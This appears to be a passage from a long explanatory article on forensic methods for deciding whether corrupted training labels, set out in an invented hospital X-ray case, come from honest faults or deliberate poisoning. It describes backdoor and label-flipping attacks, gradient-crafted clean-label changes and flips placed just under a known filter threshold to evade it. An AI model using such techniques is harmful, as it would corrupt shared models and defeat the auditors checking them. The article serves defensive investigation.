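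- **Errors at random** depend on other recorded information but not on the value that is wrong. One machine's records may contain more mistakes than another's.
- **Errors not at random** depend on the value itself. Sick patients, for example, may receive wrong labels more often than healthy ones.

*MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that distinguishes errors that are completely at random, at random and not at random. The test trains one classifier to predict which entries in a column are wrong, using the true values of the whole table, and another on the same table with the list of errors shuffled. If the real errors are no easier to predict than the shuffled ones, the test classes them as completely at random. Otherwise, it trains a third classifier without the column that contains the errors. If this classifier predicts the errors less well than the first,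 they depend on that column's true values and are classed as not at random. If it predicts them equally well, they are classed as at random.

The researchers deleted values from 101 datasets in known patterns, and the test identified the pattern about 89 per cent of the time. Chandler and colleagues later tried it on other errors, including typos and wrong units. It was right at least 99 per cent of the time for errors at random, but only 71 to 73 per cent for errors not at random, which matter most in a dispute about intent.

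An investigator could run this test on a table with one row per relabelled image, listing the true label, machine, date, annotator and difficulty. The test needs the true labels, which blind relabelling supplies. The test can still go wrong when two columns contain the same information. If only one machine photographs collapsed lungs, the machine's name reveals the true label, and the test may class errors that depend on the label as errors at random.

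The accuracy figures also come from errors that researchers inserted themselves. Such errors can be unrealistic. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a standard tool that may turn the film title "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX". Real errors come from typing mistakes, misread scanned text and systematic faults in extraction software, so the test may do worse on a real hospital's records.

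"Not at random" is easily misread as "on purpose", and researchers use the term differently. Diochnos reserves it for adversaries, but acknowledges that an earlier and widely used scheme also includes honest errors that depend on the example. George and colleagues apply it to labels from imperfect automatic rules, with no adversary involved. Rubin's definition of "not at random" covers both a radiologist who overlooks faint disease and a survey respondent who leaves the income question blank because their income is high.

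A program can produce such errors without using the diagnosis. Suppose that Hospital C's export software fails on five out of six marked images, whatever they show, and enters "no finding" each time. It would spoil 100 of the 120 labels for collapsed lungs. It would also overwrite about 567 of the other 680 labels, but the default would be correct wherever the patient was healthy. Only sick patients would get wrong labels, so the errors would depend heavily on the diagnosis. Bhadauria and colleagues use the term "disguised missing value" for a placeholder such as "Unknown" or −99. A default of "no finding" is also a placeholder, but it is more dangerous because it looks like a diagnosis.

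### Differences in patients, machines and definitions

A contributor's data can also differ from everyone else's for honest reasons, in three ways. Let x be an image and y its label.

| What differs | Formal description | Honest example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(x) changes but P(y given x) does not | A new scanner makes every image brighter |
| The label frequencies | P(y) changes but P(x given y) does not | An emergency department sees more collapsed lungs |
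| The relation between them | P(y given x) changes | One hospital records "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia |

All three differences appeared in the data for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The inputs differed because each institution had its own equipment and practices. Label frequencies differed too, with 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's images labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The relation between inputs and labels also differed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist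 had mentioned it as a possibility.

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data, here the contributor's images and everyone else's, come from the same distribution. One way to run it is to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart, then try it on n new images, half from each source. If the sources do not differ, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy will be close to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 1,000 images that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 53 per cent would be evidence of a difference.

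Zech and colleagues trained such a classifier for another purpose. It correctly identified the source of 99.95 per cent of new NIH images and 99.98 per cent of new Mount Sinai images. A two-sample test can therefore distinguish honest hospitals' images almost perfectly, so a difference between Hospital C's images and the rest would be almost no evidence of poisoning.

A narrower, more useful comparison is between Hospital C's marked and unmarked images. If the marker belongs to a particular machine, the two groups should also differ in other ways, such as contrast or grain. The investigator can cover the marker and train a classifier to separate them. Zech and colleagues found clues of this kind throughout the image. When they divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions per scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. If the classifier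 can't distinguish Hospital C's two groups once the marker is covered, the machine explanation becomes doubtful. Otherwise it remains possible, although a saboteur could have added a marker to one machine's scans.

**Label frequencies.** An investigator can estimate how common a disease is at one hospital without relying on that hospital's labels. Take a classifier trained on the other hospitals' data, which flags a share s of sick patients and a share f of healthy ones. If it flags a share r of the contributor's images and the disease has true frequency p, then

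r = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of sick patients, 10 per cent of healthy ones and 18 per cent of the contributor's images. The estimated frequency of the disease is then (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. If about 10 per cent of the contributor's images are labelled as diseased, an unusual mix of patients explains the difference from other hospitals. If only 4 per cent are, most of the sick patients are probably missing the disease label.

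The estimate assumes that s and f are the same everywhere, which is doubtful for X-rays. Zech and colleagues found that a model trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there but 0.717 at the NIH. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient's image above a random healthy patient's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Measuring s and f on relabelled images from the contributor itself is safer.

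**The relation between image and label.** Label flipping changes this relation, so a difference here deserves the closest look. But hospitals may also define a disease differently. To check for this, the investigator can have the blind readers label the images twice, once by a common rule and once by the contributor's written rule. If the contributor's labels match its own rule, its definition explains the difference. A different definition could not plausibly explain why an obvious collapsed lung is labeled "no finding" only when there is a marker in the corner of the image.

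### A marker that identified the hospital

Zech and colleagues also give a real example of an innocent marker. Radiology technicians put a small metal token on the patient, near the corner of the image, to show left and right. These tokens often looked different at different sites, and maps of what influenced the classifier that identified hospitals highlighted them. The maps do not prove that the pneumonia model used the tokens, because that model was a separate classifier.

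Other results suggest that the model learned to use some clue to which hospital an image came from. Ranking images only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai data. A model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The researchers then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two institutions. They drew 10,000 patients from each and kept the overall rate at 5 per cent. When the two rates were equal, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those institutions and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from the two institutions and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. Nobody had altered an image or a label. The model had learned a shortcut that failed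 elsewhere solely because of how the patients were chosen.

Researchers have set up similar shortcuts by accident. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2021), most published studies of its kind took their non-COVID images from a database of children aged one to five. A model could score well on such data by telling children from adults. If an investigator found a dataset like this in a shared pool, a more likely explanation than poisoning would be that the children's images were free and easy to download.

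### What timing can show

A defect's dates can help identify its cause, but the rule of thumb about gradual and abrupt change in IC3's guidance is of limited use here. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced the guidance on 22 May in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which recommends it to defence firms, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The rule suits these organisations, most of which run AI systems, better than it suits an investigator. The guidance defines drift as a change in the data that a working system receives, and it argues that attackers often want large, quick effects. It does not discuss how to compare the archives of several contributors.

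Nor does it set a threshold for "abrupt" or estimate how often the rule is wrong. A patient attacker could also add poison slowly.

Dates are more useful when the investigator can match them to events. If Hospital C's wrong labels begin on the day it installed new export software, the software becomes the most likely cause. If they begin on a day when nothing changed in the hospital's equipment, programs or staff, an honest cause is harder to find. If the hospital sent its data in a single large delivery, the investigator can use each scan's date instead of the upload date.

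### Careless collection and the pipeline rerun

Careless handling usually leaves errors in clusters. A faulty program affects everything it processes until someone replaces it, and a badly trained annotator affects only their own share of the work. The investigator should therefore count errors by machine, date, annotator and software version. To check whether a cluster could be due to chance, they can shuffle the machine names among the images several thousand times and see how often a cluster at least as large appears.

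If an investigator groups the data in enough ways, some group will stand out by chance. Among 20 equally good annotators, about one will look unusually bad at the 5 per cent level. The investigator should choose the groupings in advance or demand stronger evidence when there are many. Jung and colleagues ran two tests in sequence and halved the significance threshold for each.

A cluster does not identify the cause, because a saboteur may also use one machine or work on one day. The best test of a suspected fault is to rerun the contributor's pipeline, the full sequence of steps that turned its source records into training examples.

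1. Collect the original scans and reports, together with the software version and settings in use at the time.
2. Have someone independent of the contributor run the pipeline on a separate computer.
3. Compare each new label with the one the contributor supplied.
4. Repair the suspected fault and run everything again.
5. Run the faulty version on records the contributor never submitted.

The comparison has to be image by image. A rerun that produced 100 wrong labels on different images would match the total without reproducing the defect. There are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose 100 images from 120, so if the rerun mislabels exactly the same 100, coincidence cannot explain the match. The fault should disappear after the repair. It should also appear in the unsubmitted records, because the program had no information about which files the hospital would share.

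Real labelling pipelines contain rules that would make the same errors on every run. Zech and colleagues had too few examples to train their software to recognise hernias in written reports, so they marked a hernia as present whenever the word "hernia" appeared. This rule would presumably have mislabelled reports that ruled a hernia out.

Good records make a rerun much easier. IC3 recommends signing each revision of the data, attaching a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file does), and storing every lasting change as a new entry with a note describing it. Without such records, the hospital may be unable to reconstruct the old software, and a failed rerun will prove little.

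If a faithful rerun of the pipeline gives the right labels, something outside the pipeline changed them. That makes tampering more likely, but a clerk might also have sorted one column of a spreadsheet without the others. If the rerun reproduces the defect, the pipeline alone can explain it, but someone could still have written the fault into the software on purpose or altered the reports before the export. Investigators can check for both in the original files and the change logs.

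### Glitch tokens

Language models have a defect that looks much like a planted trigger but usually has an ordinary cause. A program called a tokenizer splits the text a model reads into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed list. A few tokens, known as glitch tokens, make a model behave strangely. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string "davidjl"* describes how GPT-4, when told to repeat that string with a space in front, wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead. Another string led GPT-3 to insult the person who typed it.

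*SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023) traces many of these strings to harmless sources, such as an online shop's code, computer game logs and the usernames of people on a Reddit counting forum. The string "davidjl" probably comes from a member who posted there 163,477 times. The origins of a few strings remain unknown.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain why such strings cause trouble. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that is common in the first collection gets its own token, but if it hardly ever appears in the second, the model never learns what to do with it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes glitch tokens to a shortage of training examples.

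A backdoor, by contrast, requires an attacker to supply enough examples to link the trigger to a response. Anyone with access to the training data can therefore count how often the string occurs. Near-total absence suggests a glitch token, while repeated pairing with the same odd response is evidence against one. Land and Bartolo counted tokens in the training data for OLMo, an open model, and found that their measures of under-training closely followed each token's frequency.

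They also compared models in a way that resembles a pipeline rerun. For each model, they took the 2 per cent of tokens that looked most under-trained and confirmed a token as faulty if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent even when prompted to repeat it.

| Model | Source of its tokenizer | Faulty tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Borrowed from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
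| OLMo v1.7 7B | Borrowed from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The defect nearly vanished when the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same data, and it returned when another model used that tokenizer. The three models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the results match what the honest explanation predicts.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They asked two open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. About 17 per cent of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 12 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task. Using a much narrower definition, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed only 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary. In a further test on ten models, Tang and colleagues fed in the same text as a different sequence of tokens. This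 repaired 85 per cent of the faulty tokens on average, which shows that the fault in those cases lay in how the text was split into tokens rather than in the words themselves.

### What a faulty export would predict

One honest explanation still fits the numbers from Hospital C well. The export software may often fail on reports from one portable X-ray machine, which also adds the bright marker to its scans. Hospitals generally use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, which would account for the many collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues found a similar quirk at Mount Sinai, where the emergency department's portable scanners stored images with inverted colours and distinctive text. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

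This fault and a saboteur who relabelled 100 marked images could each produce the difference between 83 per cent and 8 per cent. But the fault has other consequences that the investigator can check.

| If the export is at fault | The explanation is in trouble if |
|---|---|
| The marked images come from the portable machine | They come from several machines with nothing else in common |
| Scans from that machine lose their labels even when the marker falls outside the frame | Only scans with a visible marker lose their labels |
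| Large collapses lose their labels as often as small ones | The errors depend on how large the collapse is |
| Pneumonia and other diseases lose their labels too | Only collapsed lungs do |
| The errors start and stop with a change of machine or software | They start or stop when neither changed |
| The 20 correct labels have something in common, such as a diagnosis typed in by hand | Nothing distinguishes those 20 reports from the other 100 |
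| A rerun spoils the same 100 labels and leaves the same 20 intact | A faithful rerun gets all 120 right |

The readers can check the prediction about other diseases now. Hospital C labelled all 680 remaining marked images "no finding", yet patients too ill to leave their beds should often have pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. If the readers find many such cases among the 680, the fault affects every diagnosis, as a broken export would. If they find none, the investigator has to explain why the images from a machine used for very sick patients show only collapsed lungs and healthy chests.

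## Looking for signs of design in the data

A saboteur who wants the model to make a particular mistake has to choose which labels or images to change, and those choices can leave patterns that accidents seldom produce. Nearly all of these patterns resemble ones with innocent causes, so an investigator who finds one still has to work out whether it was deliberate.

### Errors that serve a purpose

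People usually confuse things that look alike, and they make the mistake in both directions. Label errors that all run one way, between things nobody would confuse, are therefore suspicious. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack called FLIP, which changes labels but not images. In one test, flipping 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made the model classify 99.7 per cent of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture. Of those flips, 1,297 were on images of trucks and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". A model trained on correct labels classified only 0.1 per cent of the same trucks as deer, so ordinary confusion could hardly explain the flips. For dogs and cats the figure was 6.1 per cent, so a dog labelled "cat" is much weaker evidence of poisoning.

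A program that enters a default value also produces errors that all go in one direction, whether or not the default resembles the correct value. The direction of Hospital C's errors is therefore weak evidence of deliberate poisoning. Checking whether the errors all hide the same disease is more useful.

### A feature that goes with one label

A backdoor needs a feature that keeps appearing with the same label, but honest data can contain such a feature too. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which some CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs had a coloured square in the corner and kept their original labels. As the share of dogs with the square grew, the model increasingly mistook ships with the square for dogs. If a clinic with healthy patients put its marker on their images, a model would learn to associate the marker with health in the same way.

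*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports a similar effect in code-analysis models trained on clean data. Some words occurred mostly with one label, and removing such a word from a working trigger weakened the trigger far more than removing any other part.

How the feature varies between images may help to distinguish deliberate poisoning from an honest defect. A metal token on a patient's chest tilts, shifts and blurs from one exposure to the next, while a mark that someone pasted in afterwards may be pixel-for-pixel identical in every image. But scanner software also stamps identical marks, so the investigator still needs the original scans to see whether the mark was there from the start.

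### Small changes with large effects

Poisoners try to get a large effect from few changes. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. Four worked almost every time when only 0.5 per cent of the training images carried the trigger. Some attacks succeeded with 50 or 100 images.

An investigator can judge whether an effect is out of proportion by retraining the model several times with the same number of wrong labels scattered at random over the contributor's images. At Hospital C, 100 wrong labels make up 0.05 per cent of the pool, and 100 random ones would probably do no visible harm. That result would show that the position of the errors matters, but not that anyone chose it, because a fault in one machine's reports also puts all the errors in one place.

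Retraining the model again with the 100 labels corrected would be more informative. If the model still missed collapsed lungs near the marker, the wrong labels would not be the main cause of the harm, and the investigator would have to look at the 680 other marked images.

### Changes calculated from a model

In some clean-label attacks, the attacker uses a model's gradients to calculate a tiny change to each pixel, so that training on the altered image pushes the model towards one chosen mistake. People seldom notice these changes by looking at the images. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86 per cent of the subtly altered images that kept their correct labels.

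If the original scan survives, the investigator can subtract it from the contributed image and examine what remains. Compression and resizing leave a residue too, so its presence proves nothing. The investigator can, however, measure what the residue does to the model:

1. Compute the influence score on the failed input, as in traceback, for the original image and again for the contributed one.
2. Note whether the change raised or lowered the score.
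3. Repeat this for many images, and for a comparison group that went through ordinary compression.

Nothing about ordinary compression favours one particular mistake, so it should raise the score about as often as it lowers it. Under that assumption, the probability that 20 out of 20 changes would raise the score is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The comparison group is a check on whether compression happens to push this model in one direction.

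This is the sign in this section that is hardest to produce by accident, because someone had to run a calculation on a similar model. A negative result is less conclusive, because the attacker may have used a model so different from the investigator's that the effect does not show up.

An investigator who has confirmed a few altered images can use them to help find the rest. The method in *SAGE* compares each training image with a small set of examples that an expert has verified as poisoned or clean. In tests with three attacks that used no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data.

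### Errors just below a known threshold

Partners in a shared project often know which filter will screen their data. Dey and Islam simulated an attacker who had the defender's scoring program and flipped only labels that would score below the filter's threshold. The filter that had performed best against ordinary flips caught 1.4 per cent of the flips designed to evade it, while a cruder filter caught 58.5 per cent of them. An investigator should therefore score the data again with a filter the contributors did not know about.

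Evasion may also leave a cluster of wrong labels just under the filter's threshold. A careful contributor can produce a similar pattern by running the filter first and deleting everything above the threshold, but deletion doesn't add errors below it. The investigator can compare the number of errors just under the threshold with the number somewhat further down, or with the number in the same range in other contributors' data. A cluster is evidence of evasion only if the contributor could have known the threshold.

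### How fast a model learns each example

The investigator can also get evidence by retraining the model. A model goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Recording the loss on every example after each epoch gives each example a learning curve.

A single mislabelled example contradicts what the model learns from similar images, so its loss tends to stay high until the model memorises it. Backdoored examples that share a trigger are consistent with each other, so the model can fit them all by learning one simple rule, and their loss often falls early.

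In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) used such curves to sort data. They prepared sets of 250 training examples of known kinds, such as typical images, unusual images, images with random labels and images with added noise, and trained a model on these along with the rest of the data. Their method assigns any other example the most common kind among the 20 known examples with the closest curves.

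The model learned typical images fastest and random ones slowest. On new examples from known categories, the method was right about 82 per cent of the time with four categories and 78 per cent with six. Accuracy fell because two of the six had overlapping loss curves. No category covered backdoored images, so one whose loss fell quickly would probably have been classified as typical.

Li and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the backdoored images than on the clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the average loss on the backdoored images was close to zero after two epochs. The loss on these images fell faster when the attack was stronger.

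Their defence amplifies this difference. For the first 20 epochs, whenever the loss on an example drops below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples stays around 0.5, but the loss on many backdoored ones still falls below it. The defence then sets aside the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest loss and trains the model to unlearn them. This cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent.

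This defence protects a model well, but it is poor evidence of deliberate poisoning because it sets aside 1 per cent of the data even if nobody has poisoned anything. When Li and colleagues ran it on clean data, every example it set aside was unpoisoned. Accuracy fell only from 89.1 to 88.4 per cent, which an engineer can accept.

Timing also matters, because after about 20 epochs of normal training many clean examples have a low loss too. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) confirm that some harmless examples end up with as low a loss as poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold can separate the two groups. Their method, HARVEY, trains a model to specialise in the backdoor and flags the examples that are easy for that model. In one test with 5,000 poisoned images, it caught all of them but also flagged almost 4,000 harmless ones.

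Harmless examples that truly belong to the attacker's chosen class are most at risk of being mistaken for poisoned ones. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a network with an extra branch that is meant to learn the backdoor. After the first epoch, the branch had also learned some harmless examples of that class. With further training, the main network learned those examples, while the poisoned ones stayed with the extra branch. Following the curves for longer may therefore clear some harmless images. But the harmless images in that experiment did not contain the trigger, so the result does not show how harmless images with a marker would behave.

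*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) compared six backdoor attacks and found that a model learns them in different ways. According to the paper, loss is a coarse measure that misses some of these differences. An investigator therefore cannot expect one curve to identify every backdoor.

### Why speed does not show intent

A model learns an honest shortcut quickly for the same reason that it learns a trigger quickly. Suppose that a very simple model has one adjustable weight for the marker, and that pᵢ is the probability it gives to "no finding" for image i. Let yᵢ be 1 if the image's label is "no finding" and 0 if it is anything else. In one training step over all the data, the push on the marker's weight is proportional to

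Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ), summed over the marked images

At the start of training, the model has not yet learned to favor either label, so every pᵢ is about 0.5. Each "no finding" label then adds 0.5 to the sum, and each other label subtracts 0.5. Hospital C's 780 "no finding" labels and 20 others give 390 − 10 = 380, which is close to the maximum of 400 and far from the zero that an even split would give.

The sum depends on the labels, but not on whether they are correct or who added the marker. A screening clinic with 780 healthy patients would also produce a sum of 380. Correcting the 100 wrong labels would leave 680 against 120, for a sum of 280, so the marker might still mislead the model. A real image model has millions of weights and must first learn to detect the marker, but the labels influence it in the same way.

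Experiments support this. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the more closely a misleading feature matched the true label, the more easily the model learned it. When the data contained two misleading features, the model learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly, so slow learning doesn't prove that a feature got there by accident either.

Researchers use the same sign to find honest shortcuts. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which studies shortcuts in network traffic classification, describes earlier methods that find shortcuts by assuming a model learns them early and easily. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests using backdoor detectors, including those based on training loss, to find ordinary misleading correlations.

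Learning curves can still rule out scattered human mistakes as the cause of the 100 wrong labels on marked images at Hospital C. If the loss on those labels becomes low early, while the loss on the 16 wrong labels found among the unmarked images stays high, then the 100 have something in common that the model can use, which scattered mistakes would not. A faulty export for one machine would produce the same pattern, so the curves cannot rule that out.

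The curves could also mislead the investigator about individual images. The 20 correctly labeled images of collapsed lungs that carry the marker contradict the rule that the marker means "no finding", so their loss may stay high. A program that treats high loss as a sign of a wrong label might then flag those 20 and pass the 100 mislabeled images.

### When only the labels have changed

FLIP leaves even fewer signs of design, because its trigger never appears in the training data. The flipped labels also have no visible feature in common, so, like ordinary mistakes, they tend to have higher loss than correct labels. A search for examples with unusually low loss would miss them.

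High loss is a poor guide too. Dey and Islam calculated that a filter based on it would have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images to catch 90 per cent of the flips in the truck test. In a similar test, where the attack made the model mistake dogs for cats, the filter would have to delete 29,393.

They had more success with audits that compare each label with the labels of similar images. The simplest one takes an image's k nearest neighbours and calculates

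d = (number of neighbours with a different label) / k

A value near 1 means that almost all similar images have a different label. Similarity is judged by features, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each image, and the choice of model is decisive. In the dog test, Dey and Islam ran the same audit on three sets of features. The AUC here measures how well the audit ranks flipped labels above unflipped ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

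| Source of the features | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw these labels | 0.967 |
| The same kind of model as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

A model that learns from wrong labels adjusts its features to fit them. By the end of training, its features for an image of a dog labeled "cat" resemble its features for images of cats, so the wrong label is hard to spot. An investigator should therefore not use the harmful model's own features to look for wrong labels.

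Another audit checks whether an image is closer to the average of some other class than to the average of its own. With DINOv2's features, it could catch 90 per cent of the flips, but it would also flag 69 correctly labelled images in the truck test and 2,082 in the dog test. After Dey and Islam removed the suspicious images and retrained, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7 to 0.2 per cent for trucks, but only from 94.7 to 24.3 per cent for dogs.

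They had first counted how many images could be relabelled without making their labels disagree with those of most of their neighbours. No trucks could be relabelled as deer, but 265 dogs could be relabelled as cats. Honest annotators are also most likely to mislabel these borderline images, so the easier a false label is to hide, the more it looks like an ordinary mistake.

This kind of audit finds doubtful labels whatever their cause, so blind readers should check the labels it flags. At Hospital C, the audit could help search the 19,200 unmarked images, of which the readers have seen only a sample. DINOv2 is a general image model and may be poor at distinguishing lung diseases, so the investigator should first test it on images the readers have already relabelled.

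### Invented data

People who fabricate records are not trying to change the model's behaviour in any particular way, but the records they invent tend to look too regular. Statisticians who investigate fraud in clinical trials have developed tests for this regularity, many of which compare one hospital with the others.

| Sign | Why invention produces it | Honest lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Copying a record is quicker than making one up | The same file uploaded twice, or follow-up visits by one patient |
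| Too little variation | Invented values stay close to what seems normal | Strict rules about which patients may take part |
| Odd patterns of final digits | People favour certain digits when they make up numbers | Staff who round their readings |
| Implausible correlations | It is hard to imitate many relationships at once | An unusual group of patients |

*Nutritional supplements and infection in the elderly*, a critique of trials of vitamin and mineral supplements, shows how an investigator can test whether an honest mistake explains suspicious data. It found that two reports gave standard deviations more than ten times smaller than those in comparable studies. An honest author might have mistakenly reported the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. Correcting for that mistake still left the standard deviations about three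 times too small.

*Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, a review of methods for comparing trial sites, describes a test that flags patients whose repeated readings are too similar, as well as comparisons of how variables correlate at different sites. *Tools of the data detective* explains that a person who makes up data may forget that two measurements normally rise together, or may be unable to imitate the relationship. A multicentre study of an antibiotic, *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, also looked for sites with many patients enrolled on one day, identical patterns of follow-up visits or very few missing values.

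Such tests can easily exaggerate the evidence. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, show that it is extremely hard to prove that data are inconsistent with chance without knowing how the variables correlate. Suppose two randomly chosen groups of patients match so closely on each of ten characteristics that a match at least that close would occur by chance only one time in ten. The probability of all ten matches would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the characteristics were independent, but one in ten if they always rose and fell together. Weight, waist size and blood pressure are partly correlated, so their combined probability would lie between these extremes.

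A careful fabricator may also pass every test. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient records can be statistically plausible. It also reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 trials and found false data in 44 per cent, including fabricated data in 26 per cent. Raw data are often more revealing. According to *Can I trust this paper?*, one journal editor asked for the data behind 41 papers with suspiciously good results. The authors withdrew 21, and the editor rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match.

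Annotators can now invent answers faster by using AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors lost their jobs for having AI do the work. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystroke records from May to July 2025 for 928 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks, and found that about 9 per cent had submitted answers consistent with AI or other outside help. The participants were answering research questionnaires, so the rate among medical annotators could be quite different.

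The outsourced answers were often better than the honest ones, so poor quality is not a reliable sign. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked researchers what they look for instead. Of the 100 who had collected written answers online, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. About 64 per cent of those 44 mentioned an AI-like style, the same share mentioned unusually fast work, and 32 per cent mentioned similar answers from different workers. Honest workers can also be fast or write blandly, and Velutharambath and colleagues consider most of these signs subjective. If an investigator suspects that an annotator let a chatbot label the X-rays, running the same chatbot on the same images may reproduce some of the mistakes.

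### Which diseases disappeared

The comparison across diseases can now test whether a faulty export at Hospital C hid the collapsed lungs. A faulty export should have hidden every other disease too, while someone who wants the model to miss collapsed lungs would not need to alter the data on other diseases.

The investigator has to compare the labels, because the model's mistakes would not help. A model that links the marker with "no finding" will probably also miss pneumonia in images with the marker, even if the only false labels in its training data were for collapsed lungs.

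Suppose, still in the invented case, that the blind readers check the 680 remaining marked images and find no disease in any of them. The marked images then show 120 collapsed lungs and 680 healthy chests, and collapsed lung is the only condition whose labels are missing.

This undermines the theory that the images came from a portable machine for very sick patients. If just 10 per cent of such patients without a collapsed lung had some other visible disease, the 680 images should contain about 68 cases. The chance of finding none would be 0.9⁶⁸⁰, or less than 1 in 10³¹. The images cannot be an ordinary sample from that machine. Either they come from a different kind of patient, or someone selected them.

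The result is less damaging to the idea of a software fault in general. With no other diseases among the marked images, there was nothing else for a fault to hide, so the investigator has not seen the software handle a marked pneumonia correctly. At least two honest explanations survive:

- The marker belongs to a clinic that follows up young, otherwise healthy people after a collapsed lung. Its doctors often write "no new findings" when the lung is still collapsed, and the software reads this as "no finding".
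- Hospital C used an earlier AI tool that looks only for collapsed lungs, and the tool had itself learned to treat the marker as a sign of health.

Both explanations are more specific than a broken export, and the investigator can check them. The clinic should appear in the appointment records, and its reports should contain the misleading phrase in the 100 mislabelled cases but not in the other 20. The earlier tool should make the same 100 mistakes when rerun. If the hospital's archive holds marked images of pneumonia that Hospital C never submitted, someone or something selected which images to send.

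The finding therefore makes the broken export a much less likely explanation and tampering a somewhat more likely one. An ordinary software failure explained the numbers well before the comparison, but an honest defect would now require an unusual clinic or tool. Deliberate selection of collapsed lungs and healthy chests would explain the pattern directly.

Even tampering would not by itself amount to poisoning. Some medical procedures can collapse a nearby lung, and a doctor with too many such accidents might change the records to hide them. That doctor would have targeted one disease and falsified 100 labels, but would not care whether anyone trained a model on them.

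## Software that tries to separate malicious from unreliable contributors

The tests described so far need someone to relabel images, rerun software and compare explanations by hand. A few researchers have tried to automate the distinction. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) presents MUD-HoG, a system with a separate category for "unreliable" contributors, who are honest but have some poor data. It is meant for federated learning, where the server receives only the contributors' updates.

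Gupta and colleagues want to keep unreliable contributors, whose data may still be useful. A cheap camera, for example, may take blurred pictures of things that no other contributor has photographed. MUD-HoG therefore excludes attackers and gives unreliable contributors half their normal weight.

### How MUD-HoG sorts contributors

The server summarises each contributor's updates in two ways. If gᵢₜ is the update that contributor i sent in round t, and the current round is τ, then

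short history = (1/3) · (gᵢ,τ₋₃ + gᵢ,τ₋₂ + gᵢ,τ₋₁)

long history = gᵢ,₁ + gᵢ,₂ + … + gᵢ,τ₋₁

The short history averages the last three rounds, which smooths out chance variation. The long history adds up everything the contributor has sent, so a steady push in one direction accumulates. The server then sorts the contributors in four steps:

1. It removes sign-flippers, who send the reverse of the update their training produced in order to damage the whole model. The server calculates the median of all the short histories and removes anyone whose short history has a negative cosine with it, meaning that the two point in broadly opposite directions.
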